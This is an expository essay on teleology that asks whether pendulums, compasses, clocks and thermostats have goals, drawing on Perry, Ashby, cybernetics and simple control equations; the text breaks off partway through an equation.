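# Goal-directedness, adaptiveness and function: whether pendulums, compasses and clocks have goals

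## What do purpose, goal, adaptiveness and function mean here?

Teleology is the study of ends, goals, purposes and functions, and of explanations that appeal to them. The word comes from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal. "Bees huddle together to keep warm" and "a knife is sharp because it is for cutting" are teleological explanations, because they explain a thing by an outcome it tends to bring about. Philosophers have discussed such explanations since Plato and Aristotle. In the twentieth century they added machines to their examples of plants and animals, and the debate shifted to what could make a teleological explanation true when no mind is involved.

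A pendulum that has been knocked swings in shrinking arcs until it hangs straight down again. A compass needle that has been pushed aside returns to north. When an open window cools a room, a thermostat brings the room back to its set temperature. An animal that runs short of food searches until it has eaten. All four end up in a typical state after a disturbance, yet most people would say that the animal has a goal, hesitate over the thermostat, and deny that the pendulum or the compass has one. It has turned out to be hard to say what the difference is.

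A few other cases recur in the literature. A marble released anywhere on the inside of a bowl rolls back and forth and settles at the bottom. The governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines has arms that spread as the engine speeds up, which reduces the supply of steam and slows the engine. A homing torpedo steers by the sound of a ship and turns when the ship turns. A clock moves its hands at a steady rate and does not correct any error, such as running slow.

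The pendulum, the compass and the marble are equilibrium systems, meaning they tend to a steady state or a regular cycle. This alone does not show whether they have goals, since a mammal's body also tends to a steady temperature.

### Persistence and plasticity

A goal-directed system is one whose behaviour is directed towards an end state, but what this requires is disputed. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), a founding paper of cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), defines a goal as a final condition in which an object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A torpedo striking a ship fits this definition. A compass needle lined up with the earth's magnetic field also appears to fit it, so the definition alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

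Later writers, among them the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel, settled on two outward signs of goal-directedness, persistence and plasticity. Persistence is continuing towards an end state, or returning to it, despite disturbances. Plasticity is reaching the same end state from different starting points or by different routes. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, illustrate both with a torpedo seeking a ship. It shows persistence when the noise of passing whales draws it off course and it turns back towards the ship once they have gone. Its plasticity is that it finds the ship whether the crew launches it from the south or from the west. A student on her way to a lecture also shows both. She stops to greet a friend and then walks on, and she would have reached the hall from the dining room as well as from her dorm.

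The marble passes both tests. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, describes such systems in terms of deflecting forces, which push a system away from its end state, and restoring forces, which bring it back. A flick sends the marble up the side of the bowl. Gravity pulls it back down and it overshoots, but friction makes each climb lower than the last until the marble lies still. The marble is persistent because this happens after a hard flick or a soft one, and plastic because it happens from any side of the bowl, near the rim or near the base. A marble that flies over the rim does not come back, but a thermostat with too small a furnace also fails to keep a house warm on a very cold night, so having limits does not distinguish the marble from a thermostat.

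Bedau classes the marble among systems that "nobody would think are genuinely goal-directed", and his "equilibrium problem" is to find a condition that would exclude them. "Nobody" is too strong, since Rosenblueth and Wiener counted a magnetic compass as goal-directed in a 1950 paper. The metaphysician Tugby notes this in *Teleology*, and he does not rule out that a marble in a bowl is slightly goal-directed.

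Tugby also uses a stricter notion of persistence, taken from Nagel, which requires the system to compensate for a change by modifying its behaviour, for instance by taking another route when the first is blocked. Bedau writes that the behaviour of a marble rolling back after a flick "automatically adjusts". One could reply that gravity and the shape of the bowl determine the marble's motion exactly as they did before the flick, so nothing about the marble has adjusted. On the stricter notion, then, deciding whether a system persists involves settling part of the dispute over adaptiveness.

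### Four senses of "adaptive"

"Adaptive" has at least four senses in these discussions, so it is unclear what it means to say that the animal adapts and the marble does not.

In the compensating sense, a system is adaptive if it responds to independent disturbances so as to cancel their effect. The American philosopher Perry, in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, set this out in 1917 with the thermostat and the steam-engine governor among his examples. He required that the disturbance vary independently of the system, that the system hold a reserve of energy which the disturbance releases, and that the response bring the system back to where it started. He wrote the whole operation as a sum:

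O₁ + Eₐ − Oᵣ = O₁

O₁ is the system's initial state, Eₐ is the environment's action and Oᵣ is the system's response. The response has to be equal and opposite to the environment's action. If a draught cools a room by three degrees, the furnace has to warm it by three degrees. The weather varies independently of the thermostat, and the furnace's fuel is the reserve of energy.

A system is adaptive in the viability-regulating sense if it regulates its own states to stay within the limits of survival. In an example Bedau takes from Nagel, mammals keep the water content of their blood at about 90 per cent. When the level rises or falls, the kidneys change how fast they remove water and the muscles change how fast they release it. This is also compensation, but here the system's own survival depends on the result. Barandiaran and Rama build on this dependence in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*,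 where they ground norms of behaviour in the self-maintenance of autonomous systems.

A system is adaptive in the modifiable sense if it can learn, changing how it responds in light of the results. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) describes a test of this ability from the psychologist Anthony Dickinson. A rat presses a lever for a reward, and the experimenter then uses conditioning to make the reward unattractive to it. If the rat presses as before, it is acting from habit, but if it stops, its pressing depended on the reward it would bring. Dickinson also requires that the animal can learn when the reward comes to depend on a different action, and he argues that rats meet both conditions.

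Finally, in the fitness-contributing sense, which biologists use, a trait is adaptive when it promotes survival and reproduction, or when natural selection favoured it in the past for having done so. A stag's antlers can be adaptive in this sense even though they neither compensate for anything nor learn. The two parts of the definition can also involve different effects, since what a trait does now need not be what first made it common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised February 2026) sketches a history in which feathers first spread through their role in mating displays, later helped to regulate temperature, and later still provided good surfaces for controlling flight.

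An ordinary thermostat is adaptive only in the compensating sense. It regulates the temperature of a room, but its survival does not depend on whether the room is at twenty degrees or ten. It cannot change its rule. If it were connected to a cooler instead of a heater, it would switch the cooler on when the room was too cold and leave it on while the room grew colder. A thermostat that learned its owner's habits would be a different case. Thermostats also do not reproduce, so nothing they do promotes their reproduction.

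One system can be adaptive in several senses at once. The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby described ultrastability, in which a system regulates its viability by modifying itself. Di Paolo (2006) explains it as a double loop of feedback. One loop runs between the organism and its surroundings during ordinary behaviour. The other starts when "essential variables", the quantities that an organism must keep within bounds to live, leave those bounds. Those variables then alter the parameters that govern the organism's behaviour, and if the system as a whole finds a new equilibrium, it has adapted.

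Many disputes about goals depend on which sense the speaker has in mind. Okasha points out that an insect flying towards a light counts as goal-directed for Nagel and for the biologist Ernst Mayr, while students of animal cognition use it as an example of behaviour that is *not* goal-directed, because they reserve the term for behaviour that stems from something like beliefs and desires. "Purpose" also has different senses. Rosenblueth and colleagues called a target-seeking torpedo "intrinsically purposeful". Perry granted that one could speak of purpose even for a thermostat, but thought it more convenient to keep the word for "plastic or modifiable adjustment", meaning adjustment that can change through experience. (Nagel uses "plastic" in a different sense, which can apply to a marble.) In Perry's preferred sense, the torpedo would have a purpose only if it could learn, so he and Rosenblueth's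 group could agree on every fact about the torpedo and still disagree about whether it has a purpose.

The argument continues even when the terms are clear. Nagel and Bedau describe the marble's motion in the same way and both deny that it has a goal, but they give incompatible accounts of what it lacks.

### Goals and functions

A goal is what a system's behaviour is directed to. A function is what a part, a trait or a tool is for. In the seventeenth century, William Harvey wrote that the chief function of the heart is to pump blood through the arteries to the extremities of the body. He was describing what the heart is for, which leaves open whether the heart itself has a goal or only the animal does. A weak heart still has the function of pumping, which is why a doctor can call it defective. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers commonly want a theory of function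 to allow for such malfunction. They also want it to distinguish functions from lucky uses, such as a nose holding up a pair of glasses.

The distinction is clearest in things that have a function but no goal. A clock is for telling the time, but as Rosenblueth and colleagues observed, the movement of its hands is not aimed at any final condition. Tugby gives the simpler example of a coat peg, which performs a function when people hang coats on it but does not behave at all. Okasha, drawing on Mayr, points out that one can sensibly ask what antlers are for, but not what their goal is.

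The function and goal of a behaviour often coincide. As Okasha remarks, it makes almost no difference whether one calls attracting mates the function of a bird's dance or its goal. But they can differ, as in a case the philosopher Larry Wright proposed in 1973. Freshwater plankton move up and down in the water over the course of a day. Experiments with lamps can show that this movement keeps the light around them roughly constant, so Wright called constant light the goal. He thought the function was to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha replies that light is the main cue the plankton respond to, but that selection more likely favoured the movement for an advantage correlated with light levels, such as safety from predators. Wright's distinction still holds, because avoiding predators is different from staying in constant light.

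A separate dispute is about what gives a part its function. Some philosophers appeal to the goals of the system that contains the part. Others appeal to past selection, to the part's contribution to one of the system's capacities, or to its role in keeping the system going.

### Does the future cause the past?

An old objection to explaining things by their goals or functions is that this seems to make a later event the cause of an earlier one. If we say that a swallow flies south in order to reach a warmer place, we seem to explain its flight by an arrival that has not happened yet. Mayr listed this objection among the reasons teleology remains controversial in biology, and Rosenblueth and colleagues thought it was the main reason for teleology's bad reputation.

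The usual reply is that the cause is something already present. When a person acts, the cause is an earlier intention to bring about a result. In a thermostat, it is the gap between the dial setting and the current temperature. Mayr himself appealed to a genetic program that exists before the process it guides. Okasha doubts that genomes work as programs, but the reply requires only some earlier inner state. He thinks an inner representation of the end state is a better candidate. Explanations by past selection don't require a future cause either, because they explain why today's animals have hearts by what hearts did for their ancestors.

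Tugby adds an argument that does not depend on any particular mechanism. A knife is for cutting even if it rusts away in a drawer without ever being used. Its function can't depend on a later act of cutting that works backwards in time, because no cutting ever happens. This seems enough to answer the objection, but it raises a harder problem. A torpedo that misses was still aiming at the ship, so anyone who defines goals by the end states that behaviour reaches must explain what made the ship its goal.

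Poręba (2024), in *From Teleology to Backward Causation*, distinguishes several meanings of "teleology" and argues that the relations among them reveal a dependence on the concept of backward causation. Even if this claim about what the concept of teleology involves is right, an engineer can explain each turn of the torpedo's rudder by sounds that have already reached the torpedo, and the cases discussed here need no other kind of explanation.

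### The two questions

The cases raise two questions. Does having a goal require adaptiveness, and if so, in which of the four senses? And does having a function require that something has a goal?

The answers constrain each other. If a goal requires adaptiveness in any of the four senses, a clock has no goal, because it adjusts to nothing. If functions also depend on goals, the clock's function of telling the time must come from the goals of something else, presumably the people who made it or who read it. Suppose instead that the pendulum, the compass and the marble have goals, and that a part has a function whenever it contributes to a system's goal. Then the sloping side of the bowl has the function of returning the marble to the bottom, even if the bowl is a hollow in rock that nobody has ever seen.

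## Is settling into equilibrium the same as pursuing a goal?

### Why the pendulum and the compass stop where they do

Two torques act on a pendulum. Gravity turns the bob back towards its lowest point, and friction opposes whatever motion the bob has. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, a set of MIT course notes, gives an equation of motion that one can arrange like this:

m l² θ″ = −m g l sin θ − b θ′

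Here θ is the angle from straight down, θ′ is the angular velocity and θ″ the angular acceleration. The bob has mass m, the rod has length l, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and b measures the friction.

No simple formula gives the angle at every later time, but the energy is enough to show where the pendulum ends up. Its total energy, kinetic plus potential, is

E = ½ m l² θ′² − m g l cos θ

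and combining this with the equation of motion gives the rate at which the energy changes:

dE/dt = −b θ′²

A square is never negative, so the energy falls whenever the bob is moving and never rises. At the top of each swing the bob stops for an instant and the loss stops too, but gravity sets the bob moving again. The energy is lowest when the pendulum hangs straight down at rest, so it settles there, unless it starts balanced exactly upside down, where it stays until something disturbs it. Gravity determines the resting place, but without friction b would be zero and the pendulum would swing forever.

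A compass needle works the same way, with magnetism in place of gravity. Lazarus and Trélat (2025), in *Optimal dynamical stabilization*, mounted a compass between two electric coils and modelled it with this equation:

θ″ = −(μB/I) sin θ − 2ξ √(μB/I) θ′

The angle θ is now measured from north, B is the strength of the magnetic field, μ is the needle's strength as a magnet, I is its resistance to being turned, and ξ measures the friction. They found ξ to be 0.3 in an earth field of 47 microtesla. On their figures, a needle pushed 20 degrees east of north swings to about 7 degrees west, comes back to about 3 degrees east, and is almost still after two full swings of just under four seconds each. Other magnets take longer to settle. In *A Magnetic Torsional Pendulum for Exploring Forced Resonance, Parametric Resonance*, Xie, Wu and Shi (2026) hung a magnet on threads with so little friction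 that it took about 44 swings to lose half its amplitude.

A compass needle lines up with whatever magnetic field it is in, so "returns to north" is shorthand. When Lazarus and Trélat sent enough current through the coils to reverse the field, the needle settled pointing south.

### A pendulum in a steady wind

A flick is over in a moment, and the pendulum then returns all the way to the vertical. A disturbance that lasts gives a different result. Suppose a steady sideways wind pushes on the bob with a force equal to a tenth of the bob's weight. A worked problem from Purdue University covers the case of a heavy ball on a string. The upward part of the string's pull has to carry the weight, and the sideways part has to balance the wind, so

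tan θ = force of the wind / weight of the bob

With a ratio of 0.1, θ is about 5.7 degrees. A light breeze would not push a heavy bob that far. In the Purdue problem, a steel ball three centimetres across hangs about 16 degrees off the vertical in a wind of 40 metres per second, and reaches 45 degrees only at 82.7 metres per second. The Wolfram Demonstrations Project's simulation *Motion of a Pendulum in the Wind* shows a swinging pendulum settling at such an angle.

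The pendulum stays at 5.7 degrees until the wind stops, then returns to the vertical. A compass magnet's resting position also shifts by 5.7 degrees if a second, sideways magnetic field has a tenth of the strength of the first, according to the equation that Xie and colleagues derive.

The pendulum resists the wind in the sense that, at 5.7 degrees, the sideways pull of the string is equal and opposite to the wind's push. But the string pulls sideways only because the bob has moved, so the pendulum can balance the wind only while the bob is away from its supposed goal. By contrast, a thermostat with a large enough furnace brings the room back to roughly its set temperature while the window is still open.

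### Perry on tending to equilibrium and maintaining it

Perry's 1917 paper gives the example of a moving body that slows to a stop, which also applies to pendulums and compasses, though the paper doesn't discuss them. We say that such a body "tends" to rest, and Perry asked what this adds to saying that it slows down. His answer was that people speak of a tendency when a later phase of a process is remarkable. Rest is remarkable because it is the absence of motion, not just a small amount of it. But the same law governs the slowing at every moment, so the body no more slows down for the sake of the moment of rest than for the sake of the moment just before, when it is still moving slowly.

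Perry said the same about water that cools until it freezes, and about the second law of thermodynamics, by which the energy of the universe spreads out until it can do no more work. That final state would matter a great deal to us because it would make life impossible, but Perry thought it was no more the purpose of the cosmos than any earlier state was.

This argument seems stronger for a body that brakes steadily than for a pendulum. The law of a braking body's motion does not single out the place where it stops. The pendulum's equation does single out the angle zero, because gravity exerts no torque there and pulls the bob towards it from either side. But the torque at each moment depends on where the bob is at that moment, and the bob's arrival at the bottom, which is what a goal would have to be, does not appear in the equation. So Perry's conclusion still holds, although the pendulum's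 resting place plays a part in its motion.

He also considered two cases where an outcome might look purposive because separate things come together to produce it. When two bodies approach each other and end up circling a common centre, gravity has connected them all along, and the orbit is only a later phase of one process, even though they seem to have found an arrangement. When two causes really are independent, as with the sailing of the Spanish Armada and the storm that followed, their meeting may have great consequences and still be an accident.

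Perry thought that a tendency to *maintain* equilibrium was different, because it requires the independent disturbance, the reserve of energy and the cancelling response described earlier. Gusts of wind are independent of the pendulum, but the pendulum has no reserve of energy for them to release. When someone pushes the bob aside, the push lifts it and so supplies the energy that carries it back down. An open window, by contrast, supplies none of the heat that the furnace puts back. The pendulum's response also fails to cancel the disturbance, as the steady wind shows.

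What would a body at rest need in order to maintain its rest? Perry's answer was an additional mechanism that restores the state of rest whenever something disturbs it, and he said that the proof of such a mechanism would be that its action regularly matched varying disturbances. His illustration was a clock. An ordinary clock tends to equilibrium, in that it runs down. It would tend to maintain equilibrium only if it had an auxiliary mechanism that tightened the mainspring whenever the tension was exhausted, and a self-winding clock is in this respect like an organism. (What the self-winding clock maintains is the tension of its spring. It could keep itself wound for years while showing the wrong time.)

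Several things that look self-maintaining fail Perry's test. A candle flame bent by a gust recovers its shape when the gust has passed, but Perry says the original causes are simply operating as before, and "the system itself does nothing to counteract" the gust. He says the same of whirlpools and waterfalls. The flame shows that having a reserve of energy is not enough to pass the test, because it burns its wax continuously and the gust does not release any of that energy to push the flame upright.

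Perry accepted the steam-engine governor and the thermostat as genuine cases. He added the condition that the heating plant must be able to cope with the usual temperature changes in its surroundings. He dismissed the objection that people designed these devices, because he thought their origin was "accidental" to how they work and that such mechanisms might have arisen in nature.

The later cyberneticists Heylighen and Joslyn make a similar distinction in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* (2001). They observe that a goal resembles a stable equilibrium because in both cases different starting points lead to the same end. But on their account, a stable system returns to equilibrium without doing any work, while a goal-directed system must intervene to hold a state that would otherwise not be an equilibrium.

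The main experiment of Lazarus and Trélat shows why the kind of work matters. They kept their compass needle pointing south in the earth's ordinary field, a position from which it would normally swing away, by applying pulses of a strong reversed field. Each pulse lasted about 70 milliseconds, and no current ran in the coils between pulses. A power supply does the work that keeps the needle near this unstable position, but the pulses arrive on a fixed schedule, whichever way the needle has drifted. If doing work to hold an unstable state were sufficient for having a goal, the pulsed compass would have one. Perry's version excludes it because he requires the disturbance itself to release the energy. Heylighen and Joslyn could also exclude it by insisting that "intervene" means acting against a particular deviation, but their condition would then be close to Perry's.

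### Compensatory, progressive and preparatory adjustment

Perry's general name for this behaviour was "complementary adjustment", and he distinguished three forms of it. In compensatory adjustment the response returns the system to its starting state. When the muscles give off too much carbon dioxide, for example, the animal breathes faster until the excess has gone. Perry abbreviated his formula for this by writing the environment's action as a Roman numeral and the organism's response as an ordinary one:

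I − 1 = 0, II − 2 = 0, III − 3 = 0

Growth does not fit this pattern, because a growing animal does not return to where it was. Perry called it progressive adjustment:

O₁ + E₁ + R₁ = O₂, O₂ + E₂ + R₂ = O₃, and so on up to Oₙ

Each O is a state of the organism, each E is what the environment does, and each R is the organism's response. The response varies with the environment so that each state is the next step towards maturity. Perry's numerical sequence is I + 1 = 2, III + 0 = 3, V − 1 = 4, II + 3 = 5, and so on until the total reaches ten. When the environment contributes three and the next step is three, the organism adds nothing. When the environment contributes five and the next step is four, the organism subtracts one. At maturity the process turns into compensatory adjustment.

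His third form, preparatory adjustment, covers animals that act before anything has gone wrong. A migratory bird starts south when the autumn air cools. Its first day's flight does not cancel the first day's cooling, and taken singly none of the later days need match either. The flight as a whole does match the coming of winter as a whole:

(E₁ … Eₙ) − (R₁ … Rₙ) = 0

The state that would have upset the bird's equilibrium, a northern winter with the bird still in it, never occurs.

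Migration is hard to describe as a return to equilibrium. A marble in a bowl rolls back only after it has been displaced, but a migrating bird leaves while it is still warm enough and has enough to eat. Anyone who hopes to explain all goal-directed behaviour by restoring forces has to say what the bird is displaced from. They could answer that cool air disturbs some inner state and that flying south restores it, but that equilibrium is different from the warmth and nutrition that winter threatens.

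Perry's formulas add food, weather and growth together, but he did not say how to measure them on one scale, and the numbers in his sequence are invented. He summed up all three forms as E + R = C, meaning that the response varies with the environment so that the result follows a constant rule. By itself, this formula would also cover the pendulum, since a push of ten degrees plus a return of ten degrees always gives the vertical. Two further requirements exclude the pendulum. The system must have a reserve of energy, and its response must cancel a disturbance that is still going on. Perry did not think that even E + R = C amounted to purpose in his preferred sense, because in all these cases the stimulus, rather than the result, explains the response.

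### Ashby's case for equilibrium

In *Adaptiveness and Equilibrium* (1940), Ashby proposed to explain adaptive behaviour in terms of stable equilibrium, although Perry had said that stable equilibrium was not enough.

He developed the idea in later work, starting from three textbook objects. A cube resting on one face is in stable equilibrium, a ball on a flat table is in neutral equilibrium, and a cone balanced on its point is in unstable equilibrium. He defined a system as stable within a region of its possible states if, wherever in that region it starts, it never leaves. A thermostat set at 37 degrees might overshoot a little and then oscillate, but it is stable if, after a disturbance to 40 degrees, it stays between 36 and 40. A thermostat assembled with one part reversed has no such limits.

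Ashby used "adaptive behaviour" to mean behaviour that regulates viability. He equated it with the behaviour of a stable system, where the region of stability is the set of states in which every essential variable is within its limits. One of his examples is blood sugar, which should stay between about 0.06 and 0.18 per cent. When it drops below about 0.07 per cent, the adrenal glands secrete adrenaline and the liver turns its stores into glucose. When it climbs too high, the pancreas secretes more insulin and the liver takes glucose out of the blood. Ashby applied the same account to learned behaviour. A kitten may walk straight into a fire or sit too far away and stay cold, while an experienced cat moves closer as the fire burns low and backs away as it flares up, keeping its skin at a tolerable temperature.

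Ashby called many more systems goal-seeking than adaptive. He pointed out that a pendulum displaced to one side develops a force toward the other. Some people had taken this kind of matched response as a sign of intelligence or life, but a pendulum has it and is neither intelligent nor alive. Ashby was willing to call any stable system goal-seeking, as long as nobody read any metaphysics into the phrase. A pendulum is therefore goal-seeking, but it is not adaptive because it has no essential variables.

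Ashby and Perry agree on the physics but disagree, first, about energy. Ashby noticed that a cube contains a fixed quantity of energy while governors and thermostats have a free supply, and he was mainly interested in systems with a free supply. But he left this difference out of his definition of stability. For Perry, it is part of what separates maintaining an equilibrium from merely reaching one.

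Ashby and Perry would also disagree about the pendulum in a steady wind. Ashby tested for stability by displacing a system and releasing it. He classed the speed of the surrounding air as a parameter of the pendulum, a background condition that has to stay constant during the test. If it changes, the pendulum has a new pattern of behaviour and may have a new resting state. On this view, the pendulum at 5.7 degrees has not failed to do anything, because it has settled where a stable system in that wind should settle. Perry would count the 5.7 degrees as the part of the disturbance that the pendulum did not cancel.

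Perry and Ashby also drew the boundary of the system differently. Perry said that compensation appears only when one takes the organism's standpoint and treats events outside it as accidental. Ashby's "system" was the organism together with its environment, and he held that stability belongs to the whole and not to any part.

Ashby's definition seems to count as adaptation some cases in which the organism does nothing. Suppose a fish lives in a warm sea of constant temperature. If something chills the fish slightly, the water warms it up again. The fish's temperature is an essential variable, it stays within the limits of survival, and the system of fish and sea is stable, so the case seems to meet the definition. The blood-sugar mechanism is a more convincing example of adaptation because it acts against a disturbance that is still under way, as when an animal continues to fast. That is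 compensation in Perry's sense, which stability alone does not require.

Stability also does little to distinguish adaptive systems if it is as common as Ashby came to believe. Cosma Shalizi's *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* quotes him on isolated systems whose present state determines what they do next: "from whatever state they have initially, they go towards states of equilibrium". A frictionless pendulum is an exception, but real pendulums come to rest. If nearly everything left to itself goes towards some equilibrium, then on Ashby's own account, what makes the cat by the fire adaptive must be that it stays alive in its equilibrium.

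## Does error-correcting feedback separate a thermostat from a pendulum?

Three years after Ashby's paper on equilibrium, Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed negative feedback as a narrower mark of purpose than stability. In negative feedback, the gap between a system's present state and its goal controls what the system does next. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the idea to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device for forecasting where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The predictor was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as behaviour that shrinks the gap between a current state and an intended one. Feedback was already in use, as Perry's governor and thermostat show, but applying one analysis to machines, animals and people was new.

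### The 1943 classification

Rosenblueth and his co-authors classified behaviour by looking at an object's output, meaning the changes it produces in its surroundings, and its input, meaning the outside events that change it. They deliberately left out how the object is built. They defined behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, and thought this definition was too broad to be useful until they had divided behaviour into kinds.

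They first divided behaviour into active and passive by the source of its energy. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy in its output. The object may have stored energy that came from outside, but the input must not power the output directly. Behaviour is passive if all the energy comes from the immediate input, as when someone throws a stone, or if the object controls energy that stays outside it throughout, as a soaring bird does.

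"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" divides active behaviour into purposeful and purposeless. Behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, which is the final condition of correlation with another object or event described earlier. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague, but they kept the concept because of what happens in voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink from a glass chooses the purpose, and the movements follow without the person choosing which muscles to contract, how far, or in what order.

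They denied that all machines are purposeful. Engineers design a roulette wheel so that its behaviour has no purpose. The clock is not purposeful because its behaviour has no final condition. Someone can use a gun to hit a target but can also fire it at random, so reaching a goal is not part of how the gun itself works. The torpedo is purposeful because its own mechanism steers it to the target.

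Purposeful behaviour then divides into behaviour with feedback and behaviour without it. Engineers use "feedback" for any arrangement that returns some of the output as input, including amplifiers in which the returned signal adds to the original. Rosenblueth and colleagues meant only negative feedback, in which signals from the goal restrain output that would otherwise overshoot it. They called purposeful behaviour "teleological" only if it used this kind of feedback.

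Finally, feedback behaviour may or may not be predictive. An amoeba simply follows whatever attracts it, but a cat runs to where the mouse is going to be. The cat's prediction is of the first order because it has to foresee only the path of the mouse. Throwing a stone at a moving target is of the second order, because the thrower has to foresee the path of the stone as well. (It is odd to find stone-throwing under feedback, since nothing can correct the stone once it has left the hand.)

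### Where the compass falls

The 1943 paper does not discuss compasses or pendulums, so its definitions have to be applied to them. A compass needle's alignment with the earth's field seems to satisfy the paper's definition of a goal. But the needle swings back with energy supplied by whoever pushed it aside, so its behaviour is passive. The paper classifies only active behaviour as purposeful or purposeless, which excludes the needle and, for the same reason, the pendulum.

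If soaring is passive, this exclusion has the awkward consequence that a vulture soaring down to a carcass is in the same class as the compass needle and has no purpose in doing so. One could reply that the vulture's muscles supply the small amount of energy it uses to steer. That seems right, but then the classification depends on where the energy for steering comes from, and finding this out requires looking at how the bird works, which the method was supposed to avoid.

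### Purpose without feedback

Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require negative feed-back", but their classification includes a class of purposeful behaviour that has none. One of their examples is a snake striking at a frog, which happens too fast for nerve signals from the eye to arrive in time to correct the strike.

The two statements are compatible if the first requires signals from the goal only *at some time*, which is close to the paper's wording, and the second is about signals during the movement. The snake fits this reading because it saw the frog before it struck. The paper's other example, a machine set to run into a luminous object, is harder to reconcile with the first statement. The machine is insensitive to light, and no signal from the object need ever reach it. The person who aimed the machine saw the object, but a person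 who aims a gun also sees the target. If the gun has no purpose of its own, it is hard to see why the machine has one.

### The exchange of 1950

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Taylor (1950) objected to the 1943 paper's definitions. He pointed out that they let a perfectly static object exhibit "behaviour" if the things around it are moving. The paper uses "correlation" only once and does not define it. The word ordinarily means that two things stand in some mutual relationship, and nearly every process ends with one thing in some relationship to another. He also argued that a torpedo would count as teleological if a ship pulled it in on a cable attached to its nose. The cable would even correct the torpedo's swerves. He doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. His own account,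 given in a rejoinder, relied on the agent's beliefs and desires.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same issue of Philosophy of Science (1950). *A kibernetikai „belső cél" fogalom filozófiai tartalmáról* (Rózsahegyi 1969), a Hungarian study of the cybernetic idea of an "inner goal", reports that they insisted human aims are irrelevant to whether a machine has a purpose. The goal of a homing torpedo is the source of the sound that guides it, and that of a mechanical dog chasing a rabbit is the rabbit. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback devices, quotes another of their examples, in which a car follows a man along a road to run him down. Rosenblueth and Wiener asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human drove it or mechanical sense organs and controls guided it.

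Taylor used the towed torpedo to show that the definition was too broad. Rosenblueth and Wiener could have replied that the torpedo is passive, since the ship supplies the energy. But that reply would also exclude the compass, a passive object that they were by then counting as goal-directed. Counting the compass is hard to square with their earlier scheme, in which only active behaviour could be purposeful. It also means that, on their view, the source of the energy can no longer separate a thermostat from a compass, and only feedback could.

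Two later objections concern what the goal is supposed to be. A wall clock that stops at eleven has reached a final condition, but nobody would call that condition its goal. According to Rózsahegyi, this is because the position of the stopped hands does not help us understand how the clock ran before. The other objection, which she takes from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, is that signals from the goal are supposed to guide the behaviour, but a final condition does not exist until the behaviour is over, so it cannot send any. The goal would then have to be the target object, which is there all along.

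Rózsahegyi answers with an example from Rosenblueth and Wiener, in which one light-sensitive machine seeks the light and another avoids it. The object is the same for both, so the goal must be a relation between the machine and the object. She adds that one cannot explain why a machine has this goal rather than the opposite one without mentioning its designer's aims. Those aims are needed to explain how the machine came to be wired as it is, but once the wiring is in place, it determines which way the machine turns, whatever anybody intended.

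### A controller that behaves like a pendulum

Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, observed that critics had attacked the 1943 paper's behaviourism and its use of the word "teleological", but that both sides had largely accepted the concept of feedback on intuition. Taylor had offered a paraphrase in which an object is under negative feedback when the effects of its behaviour act back on it indirectly and oppose what it is doing. A pendulum nearly fits this description, because the bob rises as it swings outwards, and the higher it rises, the harder gravity pulls it back.

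A small calculation shows how close the two cases are. Take a room that settles at 20 degrees in ordinary weather, and let x be the number of degrees by which it is too warm. Then

dx/dt = −a x + u + d

The first term is the room's own tendency to return to 20 degrees, at a rate that depends on a. The term d is a steady disturbance, such as a hot spell, and u is the effect of a cooler. If the cooler works harder in proportion to the error, then

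u = −K x

where K is the gain, or how strongly the cooler responds to each degree of error. Engineers call this proportional control. When the temperature has stopped changing, dx/dt is zero, which gives

x = d / (a + K)

Suppose a is 1 per hour and d is 2 degrees per hour. Without the cooler, K is 0 and the room ends up 2 degrees too warm, compared with 0.2 degrees when K is 9 per hour. The cooler can never remove the error completely, because at exactly 20 degrees it would switch off and the hot spell would warm the room again.

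Suppose the room has no cooler but opens onto a large cellar that always stays at 20 degrees. Heat flows into the cellar in proportion to the temperature difference, so the cellar adds a term of the same form, −K x. If the opening is big enough to make K equal to 9, the room's temperature follows the same curve as before and again ends up 0.2 degrees too high, so no record of that temperature could show whether a controller or the cellar was cooling the room.

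Gravity pulls the pendulum toward the vertical, much as the cellar pulls the room toward its own temperature. The steady wind that held the pendulum 5.7 degrees off the vertical would hold a bob ten times as heavy only about 0.57 degrees off. The extra weight reduces the deviation, as a higher gain would.

Some familiar feedback devices are proportional controllers and have the same defect. In a toilet tank, a float opens a valve when the water level drops. If the tank leaks slowly, the valve has to stay slightly open to replace the lost water, so the float has to stay slightly low. *The Engineering of Purpose* describes Watt's governor as keeping the engine's speed constant, but under a heavier load the valve has to stay further open, which happens only while the engine runs a little slower. So the pendulum's failure to cancel a steady wind, which counted against it on Perry's account, cannot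 by itself show that it has no goal, unless Watt's governor has none either.

### Adding a memory of past error

Engineers can remove the remaining error by making the controller respond to the accumulated error as well as the present one:

u = −K x − J ∫ x dt

This is integral control, and J is the gain on the accumulated error. The integral grows while the room is too warm, which keeps increasing the cooling. The room can settle only when the integral stops changing, which requires x to be exactly zero. Suppose J is 9 and this part of the controller is switched on when the room is 0.2 degrees too warm. The error falls to about 0.08 degrees after one hour and about 0.01 after three. By the end, the cooler removes 2 degrees' worth of heat per hour, exactly what the hot spell adds, even though no error remains.

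This looks like the difference Perry was looking for. Unlike the pendulum in the wind, a cooler with integral control can keep counteracting the hot spell while the room is at its set temperature.

However, whether the pendulum has integral control depends on which variable one looks at. Take its angular velocity, ω, instead of its angle. For small swings in a steady wind, the pendulum's equation of motion becomes

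dω/dt = −c ω − (g/l) ∫ ω dt + w

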